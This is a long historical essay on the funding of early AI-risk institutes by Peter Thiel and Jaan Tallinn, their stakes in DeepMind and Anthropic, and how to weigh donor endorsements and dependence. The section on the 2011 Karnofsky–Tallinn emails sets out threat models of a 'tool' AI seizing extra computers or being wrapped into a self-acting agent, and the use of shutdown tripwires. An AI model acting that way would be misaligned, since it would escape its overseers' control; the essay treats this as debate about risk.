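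Thiel had good reason to think the institute later changed. In 2010 it added human survival to its purpose and changed its plan from developing self-improving AI to developing the theory of it. In 2013 it put building an AI last in a list of four tasks. But Thiel was still giving when it made both changes, and his foundation gave $250,000 in 2014, a year after the second. He may not have read the forms, or he may not have minded until later.

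The date of 2015 partly fits the record, since it was the last year of Thiel's support, but "Luddite" does not. The institute's statement of purpose for that year still allowed it to build a smarter-than-human AI if necessary. The four workshops its researchers held from November 2012 to September 2013 were not an attempt to stop technology, and they bore little resemblance to a desert festival. They covered logic, probability and reflection (how a system can reason about itself).

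The word better suits Yudkowsky's position in 2025, when he wrote in *The Atlantic* that governments should stop the race for superintelligence by international treaty. Even that would halt only one technology, not science as a whole. Thiel seems to have attributed Yudkowsky's views from the 2020s to the institute as it was in 2015.

### Thiel's remarks while he was giving

Thiel's memory of his own wishes is more reliable. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, published an eyewitness report of a talk he gave on growth and innovation. The talk was probably in 2009, since he referred to an economic collapse over the previous two years. The reporter asked him what would happen when growth reached its limits. Thiel answered that there might be another collapse of the same sort, and that people would have to deal with any other trouble when it came. The reporter later wished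 he had asked why it was "so crucial to speed up innovation". Whatever the institute's position was, Thiel was evidently already an accelerationist.

Thiel told Fortune (2014) that when choosing his gifts, he looked for an issue where a gift "does some good on its own" and also "helps draw awareness to a broader set of issues." The magazine's main example was his foundation's Breakout Labs, which had funded 19 young companies in two years. One of them, Modern Meadow, received $350,000 to grow leather and meat from animal cells.

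By this standard, the Singularity Institute could have been a good investment for Thiel even if nobody there ever built a working AI. Its conferences encouraged influential people to take ambitious technology seriously, which was probably part of what he wanted. But some came away more worried about AI than excited by it, and his later remarks suggest he did not intend this.

At a lecture on his 2014 book *Zero to One*, someone asked Thiel whether he was as afraid of AI as Elon Musk. He replied that he was "super pro-technology in all its forms", according to a transcript in *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*. But he said that general AI would be "a very strange thing", more of a political question than an economic one, and compared its arrival to aliens landing on Earth. The person who posted the transcript took him to mean that the risk was real but that general AI was very distant.

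This may explain how Thiel and Yudkowsky got along for ten years. While very capable AI seemed far away, a donor did not have to choose between building it soon and making it safe, and the word "Friendly" could satisfy both men. The choice became harder to avoid once companies were making rapid progress. Thiel was among those who pledged money in December 2015 to start OpenAI, which planned to build advanced AI itself. He stopped supporting the institute that same year.

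### DeepMind

Thiel had already invested in DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 to build general AI. They needed an investor who would tolerate a project with no obvious product.

Hassabis and Legg found an investor for DeepMind through the Singularity Summit, whose guests Thiel used to entertain at home. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes a party of perhaps 100 people at his San Francisco house that opened the September 2007 Summit. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the August 2010 Summit. By Hassabis's account, he went to Thiel's party and talked to him about chess because he expected everyone else there to be pitching a company. The conversation led to a proper meeting, and Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, became one of DeepMind's first investors.

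Tallinn was also an early investor, and he joined the board. In April 2026 he told Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*, that he had known Hassabis since about 2011. People at the Singularity Institute had put him in touch with many AI researchers and probably introduced him to Hassabis. The date and size of his investment are not public.

It is also hard to say what Tallinn achieved as a director. DeepMind was a private company and did not publish its board's discussions, so outsiders cannot tell whether he changed any decision. But his seat gave him a close view of one of the most ambitious AI projects of the time while he was helping to set up the Cambridge centre. He also enjoyed the work, telling Hsu that his first ten years in AI safety were fascinating, partly because he could take part in "crazy-sounding startups that are actually making surprising progress".

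In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for reportedly about £400 million and agreed, as part of the deal, to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Hassabis later said that the founders had also made it a condition that nobody would use the technology for military or intelligence purposes. These were unusual terms for the sale of a start-up. Tallinn was a director of the company and cared about the subject, so he very likely favoured them, but the founders had their own reasons to insist, and Legg had worried about the dangers of AI for years.

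The terms of the DeepMind agreement were weaker than they sounded, because Google never announced who sat on the ethics board and the public had no way to check its work. In February 2025, Google removed from its published principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons. Those principles were separate from the agreement, but the change shows how easily a company can withdraw a commitment that outsiders cannot enforce.

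### Anthropic

In November 2020, *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn 2020) described Tallinn as the technology investor who had arguably done the most about the danger from AI. A few months later Tallinn led the first large investment in another AI company.

Tallinn had known Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for about ten years. In May 2011 Amodei was on a telephone call in which Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell discussed the Singularity Institute. Amodei later worked at Google and then at OpenAI, where Tallinn met him regularly. Tallinn offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but in the end gave it nothing, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*.

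Amodei and several colleagues left to start Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety. Forbes.kz reports that Amodei approached Tallinn while looking for investors in early 2021, but Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving. Tallinn led a $124 million funding round that year, though his own share is not public.

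Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion and ended the day valued at $1.27 trillion, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) puts Tallinn's stake at about $18 billion but does not explain where the figure comes from. If the figure is right, he owns about 1.4% of the company.

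### The case for investing

Tallinn's first argument was that investors could influence a company from inside. He told Semafor in 2023 that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". If people who worry about safety supply the money a start-up needs, its founders will not have to please investors who want the fastest possible return.

Tallinn's experience is the best evidence against this. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Anthropic did not sign, and its co-founder Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn was disappointed in all the laboratories he had funded, and told Semafor that "Plan A failed."

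Tallinn had also limited his own influence at Anthropic by turning down a board seat. He argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, the former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who joined the board but left in 2024. Tallinn told Hsu that by April 2026 the board had grown so much that each investor had less say, and that events moved too fast for someone who did not live nearby. "I don't think I can make them to do a thing," he said of the AI companies.

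That month Anthropic was holding back the general release of a powerful model, Claude Mythos. Tallinn called this the first serious counterexample to his view that companies would not regulate themselves. The decision somewhat supports choosing a cautious company to invest in, but it does not show that a seat or a stake gives an investor influence, because Tallinn said he played no direct part in it.

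Displacing other investors also works only while money is scarce. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised about 650 times as much as the round Tallinn led. Any investors he kept out in 2021 because they did not care about safety could now buy in.

The other argument, that investments can pay for safety work, has become much stronger. Tallinn told Hsu that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, including energy, and almost certainly less than $1 billion on AI safety. If his stake is worth $18 billion, selling 5% of it would raise $900 million, more than any plausible return on his Skype money alone would have provided. By his own estimate, that would fund nearly a year of all the AI safety work in the world.

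Tallinn's grants for 2024 totaled $51 million, which was large by the standards of the field but less than 0.3% of his stake's reported value in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because the shares were worth far less in 2024 and he could not easily have sold them. It will become fairer as he becomes free to sell, though early investors often have to wait months after a company's first public sale of shares.

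If an AI company increases the danger while earning its profits, the safety work those profits fund has to offset that harm before it does any good. Tallinn acknowledged to Hsu that even money for safety research can increase the danger, because many of the field's techniques have helped companies build more capable AI. "Sign uncertainties are everywhere," he said, meaning that he could be confident of having an impact but much less confident that it was positive.

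### The case against

The main objection to investing in AI companies is that they build the technology their investors fear. Tallinn saw this when he backed Anthropic. He told Semafor that it was "great to have this safety-focused thing" but that it was also "proliferation", since another competitor could make the others hurry.

Tallinn told Hsu in 2026 that Hassabis had planned for a time to build up a comfortable lead at DeepMind, then stop and use the lead to make AI safer. He said the plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and other rivals appeared, with people and ideas moving between them. By this account, Anthropic, whose first big funding round Tallinn led, helped to defeat the safety plan at DeepMind, where he had been a board member.

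The natural reply is that the race would have happened anyway. OpenAI was founded more than five years before Anthropic, and Amodei was already well known enough to find other investors. Tallinn also thought in 2023 that Anthropic was much more careful than its competitors, and that it had delayed the release of its chatbot, Claude, for safety reasons. He hoped that an unusually careful leading company might persuade others to slow down, and he expressed that hope again in 2026, after the delay of Mythos.

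This reply is reasonable for any single investor, but every investor in every laboratory can use it. It also fits badly with Tallinn's description of the companies as trapped. He told Hsu that a company that slowed down alone would drop out of the race without stopping it. If that is true, a careful company has to move almost as fast as a careless one to have any influence. In 2023 he was already unsure whether Anthropic, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work.

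Another worry is that a financial interest could bias the investor's judgement. Speaking to Hsu about why some people dismiss the dangers of AI, Tallinn cited the writer Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to explain something to a man whose job depends on not understanding it. The remark could also apply to Tallinn. If his stake in Anthropic is worth $18 billion, a 1% rise in the company's share price makes him $180 million richer, more than three times what he gave away in 2024.

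Tallinn says he kept the roles apart. He refused the board seat because he thought it would be a conflict of interest and interfere with his work for the Future of Life Institute. But the shares would have created much the same conflict without the seat. His public statements are better evidence of his independence. In 2023 he wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies could use to train new models. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement opposed a rush to superintelligence without wide support from scientists and the public. In December 2026, about two weeks after the share sale, he told the BBC that AI was helping to build more AI and said "that process needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He cited the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction.

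Self-interest is not a very convincing explanation for Tallinn's support for a pause. He said companies could keep using their current models during one, so Anthropic would go on earning money while newcomers could not catch up, and the BBC noted that some critics regard the industry's calls for rules as a way for the largest developers to protect their lead. But investors who value a company at more than $1 trillion are paying largely for future growth, and a ban on training new models would remove much of the reason to expect it. Tallinn has also asked for such limits since before the shares made him a billionaire.

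## Endorsement: what a donor's support showed about the work

Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn gave the Singularity Institute credibility as well as money. The institute had few publications, and hardly anyone was qualified to review them, so outsiders tended to judge its work by who supported it.

### When a name counts as evidence

A donor's support is evidence that a charity does good work if the donor is more likely to support good work than bad. The larger the difference, the stronger the evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a charity's research is useful, and knows that a donor supports 30% of the useful charities she examines and 10% of the useless ones. Her support triples the odds, from 1:4 to 3:4, so the outsider's estimate should rise to about 43%. If she supports useful and useless charities equally often, perhaps because she likes anything ambitious, the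 estimate should stay at 20%.

Donors may give because they believe a problem is important, because they trust the team working on it, or because they have checked the team's results and found them good. A man who gives to a cancer laboratory after his wife's death plainly cares about cancer, but he may have no idea whether the laboratory's papers are sound. His concern about cancer is also no reason to prefer that laboratory to any other.

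### GiveWell's questions

Holden Karnofsky first heard about the institute's ideas in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he found them fascinating but felt unqualified to judge them. He therefore gave most weight to the lack of endorsements from relevant experts. He assumed that any important problem had experts somewhere, and that they probably had strong objections to the institute's arguments but had not bothered to publish them.

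By 2010 several of GiveWell's followers had asked for its opinion. Karnofsky gave one that June in a short blog post, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He thought AI carried enormous risks and regretted that many people laughed at the subject, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

In the comments, some readers argued that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than ordinary charity. If a tiny chance of success were enough, donors would hardly need evidence of the institute's quality. Karnofsky called this reasoning "Pascal's mugging", a demand for money based on an enormous reward whose probability nobody can estimate. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked for him, replied that one vote in an American swing state has about a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet voting can be reasonable.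 Karnofsky agreed that small probabilities could matter. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the estimate, but he had no estimate he trusted for the institute's chance of success.

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute. He told them that he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that AI with unfriendly goals was an existential risk. But he said the famous people who ought to know better mostly ignored their arguments, and the best-placed people he knew personally mostly disagreed with them. Many impressive people had spoken at the Singularity Summit, but few had explicitly endorsed the institute's mission and its ability to carry it out.

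Staff replied that some impressive people did endorse them and that the "biggest two" were probably Thiel and Tallinn. They said Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for a good rebuttal of their ideas, found none, and become a donor. They also said Google had hired a friend of the institute for its team working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The hire was weak evidence, and Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's director, later admitted that it was not really correct to say Google had an AGI team.

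Karnofsky already knew about Thiel's support, which had evidently not convinced him. He had not known about Tallinn's, and he said a conversation with Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

He also asked whether the institute could use much more money, and staff said they had no immediate plans for it. They might improve their living and working space. Michael Vassar's proposed panel of experts needed funds but might not be part of the institute. An attempt to build Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, but they did not yet have the groundwork or the team. A new donor therefore had little reason to give that year, however strongly Thiel and Tallinn endorsed the institute. According to a comment Karnofsky added to GiveWell's 2010 post, representatives were implying by January 2012 that they could use more money but had shown no interest in explaining how.

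### The call with Tallinn

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011, with Dario Amodei also on the line. Karnofsky and Tallinn continued the argument by email until 24 June and then published the whole exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

Karnofsky began by asking whether the institute (SIAI) had produced papers or tools that were likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn answered, "My knowledge of SIAI's research output is limited." He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He wanted to see more tools, such as "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He also thought the institute had enough money for what it was doing.

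Tallinn was more confident about the staff. Karnofsky said he saw few of the technical credentials he would expect, and asked what Tallinn thought. Tallinn replied that he had programmed computers for most of his life and could vouch that the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. He had met them and his reference was sincere, but it didn't supply the technical credentials Karnofsky was looking for.

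He was most certain about the problem. He put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster in double digits" and compared the situation to a terminal disease, where doing something is better than waiting for the ideal moment. He also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei objected that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it could set it off. Karnofsky thought people could know so little about a bomb that their ideas would not help the bomb squad when it arrived.

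### AI that only reports answers

Most of the emails were about Karnofsky's question of why developers could not build an AI that worked out the best course of action and reported it to a person instead of acting on it. He compared it to Google Maps, which plans a route but does not drive the car. The AI he described would take the user's goal, use a fixed set of data to predict the result of each possible action, score the results against the goal, and display the best action with an explanation.

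Tallinn thanked him for a scenario that he "hadn't even considered", and the next day divided it into three cases. If the machine could not predict the effects of changes to its own code, it was not really more powerful than its makers. If it could predict them and made the changes, it might improve itself beyond anyone's control. If it could predict them but did not make the changes, it was still unstable, because somebody could attach a simple "master" program that repeatedly got the best action from the machine and carried it out. For example, someone might have the machine repeatedly work out what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

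Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be very dangerous in the wrong hands. But he thought research on friendly goals would not help, because a greedy owner would ignore it and a well-meaning owner who accepted oversight would not need it. He also doubted that owners would first ask the machine to improve itself. A machine clever enough to do that could probably design medicines or weapons, and its owner would want those first.

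Tallinn suspected that the prediction step was itself dangerous. A machine facing a very hard question might try to take over more computers to answer it, and Karnofsky's sketch put all such difficulties into one function. Karnofsky saw no reason why a calculation on fixed data would interfere with the world. Tallinn also expected teams to use each early version as a programmer to help build the next, while Karnofsky thought they would limit themselves to clearly safe uses, such as asking for suggestions and reviewing them.

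On 24 June Tallinn wrote that, barring other disasters, the position he was arguing against required Karnofsky to be at least 99% sure of three things together: that the first AGI would be of the reporting kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build a more dangerous kind. If the three conditions were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 99.7%, given the ones before it. At 90% each, the probability of all three would be 73%. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%.

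Karnofsky said this was not exactly his view but was close enough for their purposes. He thought it more likely that specialised AI would make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI. He also pointed out that any prediction can be broken into a long list of conditions, and said that in his view it was the institute's usefulness that required too many things to go right.

Neither man settled the technical question, but Tallinn came closer to predicting how people would behave. Karnofsky expected developers to let such systems act only when the developers were very confident that it was safe. By 2026 companies were selling AI agents that act for their users, although methods of controlling the agents were still unreliable.

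The exchange was a better test of Tallinn's case for worrying about AI than of the institute's research. Tallinn argued that his discussion with Karnofsky was an example of the institute's work. Karnofsky replied that he valued such discussions in general but thought the institute had chosen a particularly unhelpful part of the subject.

### From a convinced technologist to a good charity

The institute's staff had offered Tallinn's support as a reason to take them seriously. To get from his support to the conclusion that their work deserved more money, an outsider would have to accept several premises:

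1. Success in software makes someone a good judge of arguments about very capable AI.
2. Tallinn examined the institute's arguments carefully before they convinced him.
3. He formed his opinion independently of the institute and its other donors.
4. Few equally capable people examined the same arguments and rejected them.
5. If the danger is real, the institute's research is likely to reduce it.
6. The institute could do more useful research with more money.

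The evidence that a donor examined the work carefully is strongest for Tallinn, who spent most of a year reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and then looked for objections. He had learned from writing software how messy large projects are, which helped him predict how developers might use an unfinished AI, but he was not an AI researcher. On one difficult point he told Karnofsky that he was not well versed in the details and hoped to ask Nick Bostrom.

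Tallinn's independence is more doubtful. He said he first heard about the problem from the institute, and he had learned its arguments mainly from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had also written together, so agreement among the three men was much weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers.

There is no sign that Tallinn was following Thiel, who had begun giving several years earlier. But the two donors hardly corroborated each other, because they gave for such different reasons. The number of smaller donors is not very good evidence either, since some of them were responding to matching offers from Thiel and Tallinn.

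Even if every donor is careful and honest, looking only at donors gives a biased picture, because sceptics do not donate and rarely publish their reasons. Suppose that 100 successful technologists evaluate a worthless charity and each has a 2% chance of being impressed by mistake. The chance that at least one is impressed is 87%, and the charity can then name that person as a supporter. Nobody knows how many technologists considered the Singularity Institute and decided not to give.

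Tallinn's trip around the Bay Area was a partial safeguard, because he was looking for people who disagreed. But it lasted only several days, and many of the institute's friends were in the area. Researchers who thought the idea silly may not have wanted to spend an afternoon refuting it. Karnofsky's informal enquiries among his own friends had a similar weakness, though they suggested the opposite conclusion.

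Tallinn himself had undermined the two remaining premises by telling Karnofsky that he knew little about the institute's research and that the institute seemed to have enough money. His support was good evidence that the problem deserved study and some evidence that the staff were capable, but almost no evidence about their results.

### The 2012 critique

In May 2012 Karnofsky (2012) published a long critique of the institute on LessWrong. He had previously put his doubts down to his own ignorance, but after another year of conversations he thought they were serious objections that the institute had not answered.

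He first objected to the goal of building a Friendly AI that would act in the world on its own. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool", which reports its calculations as Google Maps does, and an "agent", which acts on them. Finally, he thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant. He concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it had would increase the danger.

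Karnofsky then turned to the institute's supporters. People had cited Thiel and Ray Kurzweil to him as impressive backers, but he had watched both speak at the Summits and thought they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which did not fit well with the view that AGI would be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky suspected both men might be supporting the Summit, or ambitious technology in general. Thiel's later account of his motives suggests this was a good guess. If either man had clearly and publicly endorsed the institute's arguments, it would have shifted Karnofsky's view "somewhat". Tallinn had already defended the institute at length on the record, but Karnofsky did not mention him in this passage.

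Many of his other complaints were about management. The institute had set no clear targets by which others could judge it, and its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and "rationality training". They seemed to think themselves unusually rational without the achievements to support it. The 2009 theft took an amount equal to 22% of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend grants later. He thought that withholding money would give the institute a reason to improve.

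### Replies and reforms

Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but not yet clearly answered in writing. He later conceded that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it had not tried very hard to get them. He defended its blog posts and conferences by arguing that it needed to find enough donors and mathematicians before it could assemble a research team.

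Yudkowsky replied to the argument about tools that "just make suggestions" sounded safe only because it was stated in English and not in mathematics. No machine can examine every possible action, so its designers must decide how it searches for good ones. People may also be unable to check its advice. If it proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they might have to trust its prediction that the protein would fold correctly. He argued that finding the faults in such a design required the same specialists as building a Friendly agent, and that the institute existed to employ them.

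He also rejected the claim that the institute had ignored an obvious solution. Prominent AI researchers had proposed many different approaches to the problem of dangerous AI, and none of those he listed had seen tools as the obvious choice. This was a good answer, but it did not show that the institute's staff were the right specialists. Karnofsky replied that the more broadly the institute defined its mission, the more a donor had to rely on the overall quality of the team, which he still considered unproven.

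Muehlhauser described his reforms in the comments under the critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute had combined its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly. He had no management experience, so he read what experts recommended, consulted people who had solved similar problems and followed their advice. When he became director and called the institute's official advisers, most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice, so the list of distinguished advisers had evidently meant much less than an outsider would have supposed.

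Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that donors had kept it going long enough to find Muehlhauser. Another commenter objected that several of the reforms had cost very little.

The institute's work became more focused. In October 2013 Karnofsky returned to question its staff, bringing two science advisers, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, according to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that Yudkowsky would next write up open problems in Friendly AI, while Muehlhauser and two colleagues handled administration and research workshops.

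### What Karnofsky later withdrew

Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that one of these issues was the risks of AI. He gave his reasons in a longer account that Open Philanthropy published. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. He learned that many of their colleagues were not interested in the institute's questions, or feared that discussing them would look unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger.

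The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) surprised Karnofsky further. He had skimmed the book before publication, found its message very similar to the institute's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a great deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that making an AI's goals match human values was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researchers using his own argument about tools. The January 2015 conference on AI safety strengthened his new view.

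Karnofsky concluded that no academic field contained the relevant experts. The lack of expert endorsements, which he had once treated as the most important fact about the institute, was therefore weak evidence of whether its arguments were right. But endorsements still influenced him, since Russell's agreement helped change his mind. Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, was by then Karnofsky's housemate. Karnofsky acknowledged that his changing social circle had played a part, though he thought it was relatively minor.

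| Objection in 2012 | Position in 2016 |
|---|---|
| The institute lacks impressive endorsements | Withdrawn as a reason to doubt its arguments about risk |
| It neglects tool AI | Much weaker: newer methods seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and hard to inspect, but he thought tools might still work |
| Its idea of friendly goals will probably prove irrelevant | Largely withdrawn: he now considered the problem of matching AI's goals to human values a real risk |
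| A Friendly agent would probably cause a catastrophe | Not revisited |
| The organisation is badly run and unfocused | He thought it had improved, but did not retract his criticism of its past |
| It avoids tests of its work | Softened: he now saw some hope for projects without quick feedback, but still preferred to have it |
| A tiny chance of success is not a good enough reason to donate | Kept, although he now believed that key staff seldom, if ever, relied on that argument |

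Karnofsky also praised the institute's researchers, writing that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the dangers of AI than they and Bostrom had. He endorsed the problem and some of the people, but did not single out any of the institute's technical results. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws. For people with very little time to investigate, he considered it highly defensible to support GiveWell's top charities instead of more speculative work.

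## Dependence and counterfactual difference

In February 2011 the Singularity Institute's staff had no immediate plans for extra money. The institute's tax returns give its income and spending, so it is much easier to estimate how much money it would have lost without Peter Thiel than to judge whether he changed what it became.

Dependence is how far an institution's work would shrink if one donor stopped giving. It is easiest to estimate for the first year or so, before the institution has had time to replace the donor. Counterfactual difference is the gap between what happened with a gift and what would have happened without it. Estimating it means guessing, among other things, what other donors would have done.

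A donor can matter a great deal by one measure and very little by the other. Suppose a patron pays £500,000 of a theatre's £1 million annual budget, but the city council would have paid £450,000 if he had never offered. The theatre would be in serious trouble if he left suddenly, yet he has added only £50,000 a year to its budget. Another donor supplies only 0.2% of the budget, but her £2,000 pays for a fire inspection that the theatre needs in order to open and that nobody else will fund.

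### Thiel's share of the Singularity Institute's income

A donor's share is the gift divided by the institution's total income. The gap the donor would leave is the institution's spending minus its income from other sources. The table shows both for 2010, first using the rough figures that staff gave Karnofsky and then using the institute's tax return, as published by ProPublica.

| | Staff estimate, lowest income | Staff estimate, highest income | Tax return |
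|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $500,000 | $700,000 | $914,898 |
| Thiel's gifts | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Thiel's share | 50% | 36% | 27% |
| Income without Thiel | $250,000 | $450,000 | $664,898 |
| Spending | $500,000 | $500,000 | $644,669 |
| Result | Gap of $250,000 | Gap of $50,000 | Surplus of $20,229 |

The tax return is the better source, and it suggests the institute was much less dependent on Thiel. He provided 27% of its total income, or 33% of its donations, and the institute could have paid its bills for the year without him. Staff were describing the year to February 2011, which doesn't exactly match the tax year, so some of Thiel's $250,000 may belong on the next return.

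One year is also too short a test. Without Thiel's money, the institute would have ended 2010 with about $190,000 in reserve, enough for three and a half months, instead of $440,000. It ran a small deficit in 2011 even with his support. His gift for that year is unknown, but if it was $150,000, roughly the average of his undated gifts, two years without him would have left the institute with about $30,000, close to what it had at the end of 2004. Its leaders would have cut something before then, most likely the Visiting Fellows Program, which cost $180,000 a year and was about to end anyway.

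Reinhart, who had seen only the returns up to 2009, reached a similar conclusion. He said the institute relied heavily on major donors and thought a large fall in donations would force it to do less. He welcomed their support but wanted a broader base of donors.

The institute received $4,993,243 in donations from 2010 to 2014. Thiel's gifts known to date from those years total $500,000, or 10%. Even if every dollar credited to his foundation on the institute's donor list had arrived in those five years, his share would have been 33%. Any gifts he made personally could raise these figures, but on the available evidence he was a large donor, not the main source of funds. In 2014 his $250,000 was about 20% of donations. Losing it would have turned a surplus into a deficit of $70,000, when the institute had $2.2 million in reserve.

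### Estimates for Oxford and Cambridge

No reliable estimate is possible for the first few years of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The Oxford school's original grant averaged £186,000 a year, but the value of the European Union's contribution is unknown, as is how FHI divided it with its project partner, the Uehiro Centre. FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, so losing the school's grant would probably have ended most of its work.

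The figures for 2014 are much better. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) records an annual budget of about £700,000, which paid for 12 staff. Beckstead worked for FHI and warned readers that he might have asked easy questions, but the financial answers are specific. More than 80% of the money came from industry and academic funders through two large projects, ending in August 2015 and April 2016. These were almost certainly the school's programme on future technology and the collaboration with the insurer Amlin, which the notes list among FHI's programmes.

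The school's programme was worth about £400,000 a year, or 57% of FHI's budget. FHI had £100,000 in reserves and general funds, enough to replace the school's money for three months. It had recently used some of its reserves to pay two researchers who were between grants. Bostrom's salary came from the project due to end in August 2015, and FHI had not yet found a replacement.

This was dependence on the Oxford school more than on James Martin, who had died the previous year.

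FHI depended on other patrons for particular posts. Alexander Tamas, a private donor, paid for a fellowship held by the AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey until summer 2015. If Tamas had stopped giving, most of the institute would have carried on, but Dewey would have needed other funding.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had received £60,000 in seed funding from Jaan Tallinn by April 2014, according to Beckstead's notes. That was about $100,000, roughly half of the nearly $200,000 reported in later accounts, which may include gifts he made afterwards. CSER had received another £24,000 from other sources, so Tallinn had supplied about 71% of its cash. Including the £50,000 a year that another donor had promised for three years lowers his share to 26%.

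Both percentages leave out the most expensive contributions, such as Huw Price's salary, which Cambridge paid. But without Tallinn's money, nobody would have been paid to organise the centre.

### Whether the institutes would have existed anyway

A patron may determine whether an institution exists, or only when it starts, how large it becomes or where it is based. People who call a donor "essential" often don't say which of these they mean.

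The Singularity Institute was more than five years old when Thiel made his first recorded gift, so its founding did not depend on him. It could probably have survived without him too, because it was cheap to run and had other donors. In 2007 Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell together gave $198,000, while Thiel gave $125,000. Tallinn later found the institute through one of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, not through Thiel.

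On the other hand, the institute was tiny before Thiel arrived. Its reported balance at the start of 2006 was $95,105, which may already have included some money from his first matching drive. Reinhart attributed the growth in donations from that year to new large donors. Some of them may have given because a famous investor had done so. Without Thiel, the first Singularity Summit might have been smaller or later, or might not have happened.

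This evidence better supports the claim that Thiel helped the institute grow larger and sooner than the claim that it needed him to survive. Without him, it would probably have spent several more years as a charity with one researcher and some volunteers. He had little to do with its location, since it moved to California before his first recorded gift.

Brian and Sabine Atkins have a better claim to have made the institute possible. If they paid for Yudkowsky's research grants, they kept its only researcher at work when hardly anyone else was interested, perhaps for much less than Thiel later gave. But Yudkowsky was already writing about the singularity before they founded the institute. Without the Atkinses, he might have written many of the same essays while working as a programmer.

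Martin's effect on FHI was probably larger. Sandberg wrote that Martin's role "cannot be overstated" and that the most surprising thing about FHI was that it started at all. Sandberg owed his job to Martin's money, so he had reason to be grateful, but he also saw how the institute began. His claim is convincing because FHI lacked almost everything that ordinary funders looked for. A research council might have paid Bostrom to write a book, but was much less likely to pay him to hire several people from different disciplines and let them choose their own questions.

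One argument that something like FHI would have appeared anyway is that Bostrom was already at Oxford, had been publishing on existential risk for several years, and was looking for money. The Uehiro Centre, which opened in 2003, shared several of his interests and hosted FHI for a long time. It could have housed a smaller, European-funded group working on human enhancement, and that group might gradually have turned to studying human extinction.

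Such a group would have been a poor substitute in its early years. It would have had to fit its work more closely to its grants and might not have had its own name or director. Bostrom's post was also temporary, so he could have left Oxford before finding another patron. His research would probably have continued without Martin, but Oxford would probably not have had an institute for the future of humanity by the end of 2005.

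FHI's position had changed by 2013. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), Shulman, a research associate at FHI, said it won academic grants reliably enough to survive. One of its main academic funders was still Martin's school, so this is weaker evidence of independence than it sounds. But FHI had published widely by then and could cite that record when applying to other funders.

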